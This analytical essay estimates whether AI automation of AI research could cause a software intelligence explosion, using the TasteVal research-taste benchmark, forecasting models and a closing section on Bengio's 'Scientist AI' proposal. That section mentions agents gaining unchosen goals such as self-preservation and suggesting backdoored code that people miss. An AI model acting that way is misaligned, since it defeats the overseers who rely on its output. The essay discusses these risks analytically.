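In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure diminishing returns by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the same chips can run twice as many researchers every time efficiency doubles. If the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, then one, two and four researchers need 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they need 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, which means r is above 1.

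If researchers never duplicate each other's work, r is 1/β. In Eth and Davidson's example, the workforce doubles along with efficiency, so m is in effect 1. If only taste improves, m is probably smaller, and r has to exceed 1/m for the improvement to feed on itself. At m = 0.248, r would have to be above about 4.

Eth and Davidson drew on Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software, which count researchers as the input. The median was 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their guess for AI to between 1 and 4 because AI gains from fine-tuning and from new abilities that efficiency figures miss, as well as from better training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers in the historical data had more compute every year, and some of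 the progress credited to them may have come from that compute. The AI Futures Model's median β of 0.315 corresponds to an r of 3.2, which is above the fixed-hardware range.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the size of this correction. By their estimates, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, while OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. If staff are the only input, r is 1.3. If compute is also an input, weighted at two thirds because it makes up about two thirds of research spending, total research input grew 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.96. That value applies when both inputs grow. If AI adds only labour while chips stay fixed, labour's one-third weight cuts r to about 0.3.

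Ho and Whitfill think the true r could be higher, because labs also learn from academic research, where staff and compute have grown more slowly. But they also had to assume that software progress has been steady.

Whether the last cut applies to taste depends on where taste enters the formula. If taste works like extra labour, its weight is one third. If it multiplies compute, its weight is two thirds. If it multiplies all of throughput, as in the AI Futures Model, it keeps its full weight. The table shows how large m must be in each case for taste to sustain its own growth.

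| Source of β | β | Taste as labour | Taste as compute | Taste multiplies everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, median | 0.315 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Image recognition, counting researchers only | 0.71 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill, counting compute | 1.05 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

The required m varies tenfold across the table, so a good measurement of m alone would not answer the question. TasteVal's compute multiplier is closest to the last column, but only while chips are the bottleneck.

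### The threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask more broadly when AI could accelerate its own progress by any route, with human labour and compute held constant. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. This is the same ratio of growth rates that Ho and Whitfill calculated. The second is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many points the index gains as efficiency improves. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling.

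The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, which works out at about 9% a point (ln 4/16). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research output by less. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, so the 16-point average may understate the effect of the latest point.

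The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that, counting every part of the process, efficiency improves tenfold a year. If so, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below their 9%. But research input may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

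### Adding taste to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work. In their calculation, a better model helps only because each unit of inference compute does more research. How much it helps depends on γ, which describes how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn add a second channel, in which better taste makes each unit of experiment compute go further. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. That is a gain of ln 2/4.6, or 0.151, per point. In a lab that spends nothing on people, the loop sustains itself if

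γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share on experiments) > 0.154

In a lab that spent everything on experiments, taste alone would fall just short of the threshold. If the lab also had any sizeable budget for AI researchers, the total would pass the threshold once γ was above about 0.21. This applies only if γ does not already include better taste, which is hard to know because γ comes from studies of how training and inference compute trade off.

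The result also depends on full automation. Better AI taste does not improve experiments that people still choose, and money spent on salaries counts towards neither term. The table shows the formula's results for three ways of dividing a research budget.

| People | AI researchers | Experiments | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.225 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.151 | 0.181 | 0.211 |
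| 33% | 47% | 20% | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| 33% | 27% | 40% | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.140 |

If a third of the budget goes to people, the loop sustains itself only when γ is high and experiments take less than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spends between 25% and 41% of its research budget on researchers and most of the rest on experiments. A lab like that is in the bottom row, below the threshold at every γ. If it replaced its people with equally good AI researchers at the same cost, 60% of the budget would go to AI researchers and 40% to experiments. It would then pass the threshold at both of the higher values of γ, so the change could come suddenly.

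Progress may be able to accelerate indefinitely without full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models research as a set of tasks that AI takes over one by one without ever finishing. In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It must keep taking over tasks, or the remaining human ones limit progress. It must also need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips can't run enough AI on all its tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing compute, with wide intervals, and indefinite acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out experiment compute, so 49% is too high if experiments are the bottleneck.

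### From one chip to a date

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, chose in August 2026. His settings imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the index, and a taste-only singularity occurred in 51% of runs. Replacing the 8 with TasteVal's 4.6 raised that share to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The model defines superintelligence as AI well beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

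At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, TasteVal's rate gives an m of about 0.98, and Kokotajlo's gives about 0.56. The rate before GPT-5.2 gives 0.29, close to the forecasters' median guess from 2025, so the jump to 88% depends on less than a year of model releases. The 95% interval for TasteVal's rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's 8, so the data do not show that he was wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland supported TasteVal's design, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check on their model.

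The calculation assumes that taste grows as fast in frontier research as it does in TasteVal, whose tasks give each researcher 40 hours on one chip. The larger test of the optimiser in the earlier example took 960,000 chip-hours, 24,000 times as many. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short, the multiplier doubled more slowly at smaller budgets, although the rate stayed within the original interval for budgets of 10 hours or more. If that pattern continued, taste would grow faster at larger budgets, but nobody has tested this near frontier scale. Hiding the score cut the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, which is weak evidence that messier problems lower the level of taste without changing how fast it grows.

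TasteVal also gives every researcher a problem that someone else chose. The 88% figure is based on the assumption that AI improves at choosing problems as fast as at solving them, and Jaffe and Sherburn accept that their result is an upper bound if problem choice improves more slowly. If overall taste is the geometric mean of the two skills and AI gets no better at choosing problems, m falls from 0.98 to 0.49, below Kokotajlo's original setting. AI might improve at both skills at the same rate, but a model gets much slower feedback on its choice of problems.

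The improvements AI finds may also run out. TasteVal's best submissions mostly adapted known methods, and Cunningham and colleagues show how gains of that kind can produce a temporary spurt. If training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that step's compute to a tenth makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but further improvements to it can't push the gain past 2. They also give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to the scale of the training run. In that case, with compute fixed, taste could keep improving while the resulting models stopped getting better.

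The forecasters' latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies more on Anthropic's recent pace than on TasteVal. They infer from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now think an AI that matches the best human researchers, and makes them unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives an arrival date of July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028.

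When the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, the median date was February 2027. In the median simulation of these, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Their model needs good taste to produce so large a speed-up, so keeping only these simulations amounts to assuming that taste is well advanced. If Anthropic sped up partly by running more experiments, this method wrongly attributes to taste gains that came from chips. The forecasters admit that the result was unexpected under their model and that they could not establish why.

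The 1.7 comes from METR's central estimate that the pace doubled, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. If AI caused only 44% of the increase, as Tadepalli's separate analysis of Anthropic suggests, the speed-up from AI is about 1.4. If AI's share stays at 80% but the pace rose 1.4-fold, as METR found across all developers, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3.

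## How much could a model that only gives advice speed up AI research?

Forecasts in which better AI taste leads to still better taste assume an AI that directs every experiment. An advisory model only tells researchers what it would do. A simple calculation from the best measurement of AI taste so far suggests that such a model could make a frontier lab's overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, though most corrections to that figure lower it.

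### What advice can change

A model that only gives advice can improve a lab's choice of problems, its experiments and its reading of the results. Choosing better problems could have the largest effect, but it has the least evidence behind it.

If the adviser can predict results well enough, the lab can skip some tests. Suppose 100 tests are waiting for chips and ten of them would succeed. The adviser recommends skipping 50, including two that would have succeeded. The lab then finds eight improvements with half the chips and can use the other half on the next ideas in the queue, so it finds 1.6 times as many improvements per chip. An adviser that chose 50 tests at random would reject five good ideas on average and gain the lab nothing.

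Advice cannot add chips, run code or confirm that a method works at full scale, but advice about code can have much the same effect as adding chips. If an adviser notices that a training program uses only 50% of the chips' capacity, and an engineer raises that to 75%, the lab has in effect 1.5 times the experiment compute. The same fix in the main training run equals about two months of progress, if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that such gains are limited, since a program that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Gains from better experiments have no such obvious limit.

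### From a compute multiplier to a speed-up

On TasteVal, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experiment compute as Opus 5.5. If a lab replaced that expert's judgment with the model's, the effect would be the same as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights on labour and compute, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of the square root of 2.3, or about 1.5. If compute's weight is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from research spending, the factor is about 1.7.

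Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that better algorithms account for half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest. On that assumption, an adviser that made algorithmic progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. A year's progress would then take about nine months. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, the same adviser would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

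Estimates of compute's weight vary much more widely than this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa, gives compute between 65% and 88% of the weight and labour the rest. Kwa describes his settings as basically educated guesses. Forethought cites interviews for *AI 2027* in which AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, that implies a weight of 22% for compute, because 0.1 to the power of 0.22 is about 0.6.

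| How compute and advice enter | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's weight 0.22 (*AI 2027* interviews) | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Compute's weight 0.5 (Forethought) | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Compute's weight 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Compute's weight 0.88 (top of METR's range) | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Fixed proportions, chips scarce, advice saves compute | 2.3× | 1.65× |
| Fixed proportions, chips scarce, advice only saves labour | 1× | 1× |

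People who think chips limit AI progress should expect more from good experimental advice than people who think labour does, unless the advice only saves researchers time.

The 2.3 estimate has a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, which at equal weights corresponds to an overall speed-up of between 4% and 55%. The calculation treats all of the model's advantage as saved compute. If the advantage came entirely from a higher hit rate, algorithmic progress could speed up by the full factor of 2.3. TasteVal does not measure how much of the advantage comes from each source.

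### Better than whom?

A lab gains only the difference between the adviser's judgment and its own, which may be better than that of TasteVal's experts.

TasteVal's baseline is the best of about three experts per task. The best of three people picked at random is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. In the AI Futures Model, each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by about 1.5, so that person's taste is about 1.4 times the median. If TasteVal's experts resemble a lab's staff, a rough estimate is that Opus 5.5 has about 3.3 times the taste of the median researcher, slightly less than the best researcher in a thousand.

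A team of typical researchers that let the model choose its experiments would then make 1.8 times the algorithmic progress, at equal weights. A lab whose best person already chooses the experiments would gain nothing by replacing that person with the model. It could still gain from a second opinion, since an adviser that is no better overall will make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the adviser that rejected half of the queue was useful even though it proposed no experiments.

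Labs also have such advisers already. Anthropic's researchers can presumably consult the company's own Opus 5.5 whenever they like. A new adviser would help them only to the extent that it is better than Opus 5.5, and some of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic may already come from advice.

### From the test to a frontier lab

Real research rarely offers a clean score. If hiding the scores halved Opus 5.5's multiplier, as it did for Opus 5.0, the remaining multiplier of 1.1 would speed up research overall by only about 3%. That estimate is probably too low, since the experts might have done worse without scores too.

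The tests also used a single chip for 40 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the work done within shorter budgets, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget of ten hours or more. This is mildly reassuring, but a large test at a frontier lab can use thousands of times as many chip-hours.

A bigger difference is that TasteVal's researchers ran one experiment at a time. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and could learn from each before designing the next. If each experiment took ten days, as the large tests of the invented optimiser did, running 24 in a row would take eight months. A lab would instead run many at once, so an adviser whose strength is learning from results would have fewer chances to use that strength. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using parallel compute than serial compute, but they did not measure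 this.

Compute spent confirming winners at scale also limits the gain. If confirmation takes 40% of a lab's experiment compute, and an adviser cuts only the remaining 60% by a factor of 2.3, the lab can do 1.5 times as much research with the same chips.

### Who carries out the advice?

In TasteVal, having a separate Coder write the code did no measurable harm. A monitor rejected only about one in 45 of the descriptions Opus 5.5 wrote for the Coder, compared with about one in nine of those written by the best human experts. Most of the rejected human descriptions left out something the Coder needed to know.

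The Coder was an AI, however, and could start work at any hour. A human engineer who took half a day over each of Opus 5.5's 24 experiments would need twelve working days to use 40 chip-hours, and unless other work filled the gaps, the chip would be idle about nine tenths of the time. Human labour would then be the limit, and saving compute would hardly matter. People also absorb advice slowly. In the version of TasteVal that forced Opus 5.0 to think between experiments, the model could write 200,000 tokens before the next one, which is about 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading. A researcher would read a summary and either trust it or spend days checking it. They would probably check surprising advice most carefully, and good advice is most valuable when it is surprising.

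TasteVal did not test a person who takes a model's advice. If a researcher follows the advice on half of the tests and ignores it on the other half, the lab needs 1/2.3 of the usual compute for the first half and the full amount for the second. Its compute multiplier then falls from 2.3 to 1.4.

A lab can avoid these delays by passing the adviser's suggestions to a coding agent. A researcher might still approve every step, but someone who approves 24 plans in two days without studying them contributes little judgment. The adviser and the coding agent together then come close to an autonomous researcher, though neither is one alone. To get the speed that TasteVal measured, a lab would probably have to give up much of the human control that makes an advisory model attractive.

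### What the thinking costs

Long reasoning uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. An average Opus 5.5 attempt at a TasteVal task cost $282. About $100 of that was for the chip, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The other $180 or so paid for inference by the Researcher, the Coder and the models that supervised them.

At this scale, the cost of inference cancels out the saving in chip time. With a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieves in 40. Those 17 hours would cost $123 at the model's average rate of spending, compared with $100 for the expert's 40. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since the $100 leaves out the expert's pay and use of the Coder. But a lab with many researchers and few chips would save no compute by consulting Opus 5.5 about experiments this small.

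The cost of inference matters much less for larger experiments, because the adviser does not have to think 600 times as long about a test that costs 600 times as much. The small test of the invented optimiser cost $61,000, and $182 of inference would add 0.3% to that. An adviser with a multiplier of 2.3 gives a net gain as long as its inference takes less than 57% of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments. If it takes a fifth, the net multiplier is 1.8.

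Outsiders do not know what share of R&D compute inference takes now. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data and found none. The closest evidence is from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who use the most tokens each use more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If 1,000 researchers used that much on 250 working days, the bill would be $1.75 billion a year. That is about 7% of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2026, if half of its $50 billion compute budget goes to R&D. Much of this use is agents writing and running code, so a model that only gives advice should cost less.

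Labs can also pay for more thinking instead of waiting for a better model. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to think between experiments did about as well as Opus 5.5 but cost 42% more.

The table applies several discounts to the multiplier of 2.3. The assumptions are that labour and compute have equal weights and that algorithms supply half of all progress. Each row except the last applies one discount.

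| Discount | Remaining multiplier | Algorithmic progress | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.52× | 26% |
| Inference takes a fifth of experiment compute | 1.84 | 1.36× | 18% |
| The lab's own judgment is 1.5 times as good as the experts' | 1.53 | 1.24× | 12% |
| Confirming takes 40% of experiment compute | 1.51 | 1.23× | 12% |
| Researchers follow half of the advice | 1.39 | 1.18× | 9% |
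| No clean score | 1.13 | 1.06× | 3% |
| Confirming takes 40%, and researchers follow half of the advice | 1.20 | 1.10× | 5% |

The discounts overlap, so multiplying them all together would exaggerate their effect. Still, applying any two or three of them leaves a gain of 10% or less. For a model like Opus 5.5 that only gives advice, a gain of 5 to 15% seems more plausible than one of 30 to 40%. A lab with weak judgment and plenty of coding agents could gain more.

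### Bengio's Scientist AI

The reason to want a model without autonomy is safety. Yoshua Bengio's group has developed the idea furthest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training methods can give AI agents goals that nobody chose, including self-preservation. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. The system's world model generates theories that fit the data and gives each a probability, and its inference machine answers questions by weighing the answers those theories imply.

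Such a system would suggest experiments that distinguish between the competing theories, and people would run them and add the results to its data. Bengio and colleagues judge an experiment by its information gain, which is how much its result should reduce uncertainty about the theories.

Suppose a lab thinks the gain from a new optimiser is equally likely to fade or to last in large models. One test has a 90% chance of showing a decline if the gain fades and a 10% chance if it lasts. For a second test, the chances are 60% and 40%. The first test provides 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question, and the second provides 0.03, so the first is about eighteen times as informative. A lab short of chips would also have to consider the price. The large test of the invented optimiser cost 31 times as much as the small one, so a lab might learn more per dollar from the less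 informative test.

Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to propose informative ones. The system would invent an experiment, pick a theory at random, weighted by its probability, and predict the result if that theory were true. From many such imagined results, a second network would learn to estimate an experiment's information gain, and the first would learn to propose experiments with high estimates. All this happens before anyone uses compute on a real experiment. The method works only if the predictions are good, and on TasteVal the best models had closed only about half the gap between a naive forecast and a nearly perfect one.

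AI research is one of three uses that Bengio and colleagues propose for their system, along with helping scientists in other fields and checking the actions of AI agents. They want it to help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. Its advantage would be that researchers could trust it, whereas an agent with its own goals might suggest code with a back door that people might fail to spot. This argument is about which AI systems should help with dangerous research, and it gives little indication of how much they would speed it up. The same research skill would presumably help a lab test optimisers too.

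A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who listen to it. Bengio and colleagues discuss predictions that make themselves come true, and research advice has a mild version of this problem. If an adviser says an idea will fail, the lab skips the test and never learns whether the adviser was wrong. The lab could run one in ten of the rejected tests anyway to find out how often the adviser was mistaken. In the example of the 100 queued tests, this would reduce the gain from 1.6 to 1.5 times.

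A harder problem is that research advice improves with feedback. Bengio and colleagues want the system to answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, and warn that feeding it its own answers and their consequences would turn it into an agent. But researchers rely on this kind of feedback, and so did the models in TasteVal, which kept notes, read their results and planned the next step, typically over about two days. In the Scientist AI cycle, people would receive each result and ask the next question. This slows the cycle, and if people merely pass messages along, the system loses some of its safety.

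Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor has no stake in the outcomes it forecasts, and developers would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. The design moves any planning into separate code that people can inspect, and the Predictor would estimate the risk of harm before the system released an answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The proof covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not people misusing an honest one or building it into an agent.

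The safety argument does not apply to today's reasoning models, even when people use them only for advice. Labs train those models partly by rewarding successful outcomes, which the 2026 proposal rules out if the reward depends on the effects of the model's answers in the world. The speed estimate does not apply to a Scientist AI either. None of the 20 models in TasteVal is one, so the multiplier of 2.3 does not measure how good a Scientist AI would be at designing experiments. If good taste comes from rewarding successful research, the safer model might be a worse adviser.

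### Could advice alone drive rapid progress?

With experiment compute fixed, Forethought expects much larger gains from AI thinking. It estimates that algorithmic progress will become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, once AI can automate all of AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that the resulting feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

Forethought's scenario, taken from its interviews, has 30 fast copies of each researcher. Forethought assumes that the extra copies partly duplicate each other's work, so they speed up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times. Faster thinking multiplies this by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of 15 times. But these copies do every part of the job, and nobody pauses to let people understand what they have done. If thinking takes half of researchers' time and an adviser does all of it instantly, the researchers get twice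 as much done, but algorithmic progress speeds up only 1.4 times.

This comparison treats advice as labour, but the strongest case for rapid progress from advice is that taste makes each experiment worth more. METR notes that its forecast leaves this out, and that progress could be faster if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient. If TasteVal's multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will go from 2.3 to 10 in about six months and to 100 in about sixteen. At equal weights, overall progress would be 2.1 and 5.5 times as fast, respectively, not counting any help the adviser gives in building its successor.

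For that to happen, the trend would have to hold in frontier research, and engineers or agents would have to carry out the advice as fast as the model gave it. The model would also need to find larger improvements, or ways to confirm them with much less compute. If it only picked successful ideas more often, and confirming them still took 40% of experiment compute, even perfect advice would make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast.

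The modest estimates may also be wrong, because they assume that models will stay close to the best human researchers and that confirming a method will keep taking a lot of compute. An adviser that could reliably tell from a small test whether a gain would survive in a large model would undermine both assumptions, because a lab could skip most of its failed large tests and confirm the rest with less compute. No published test, including TasteVal, is designed to measure that skill.
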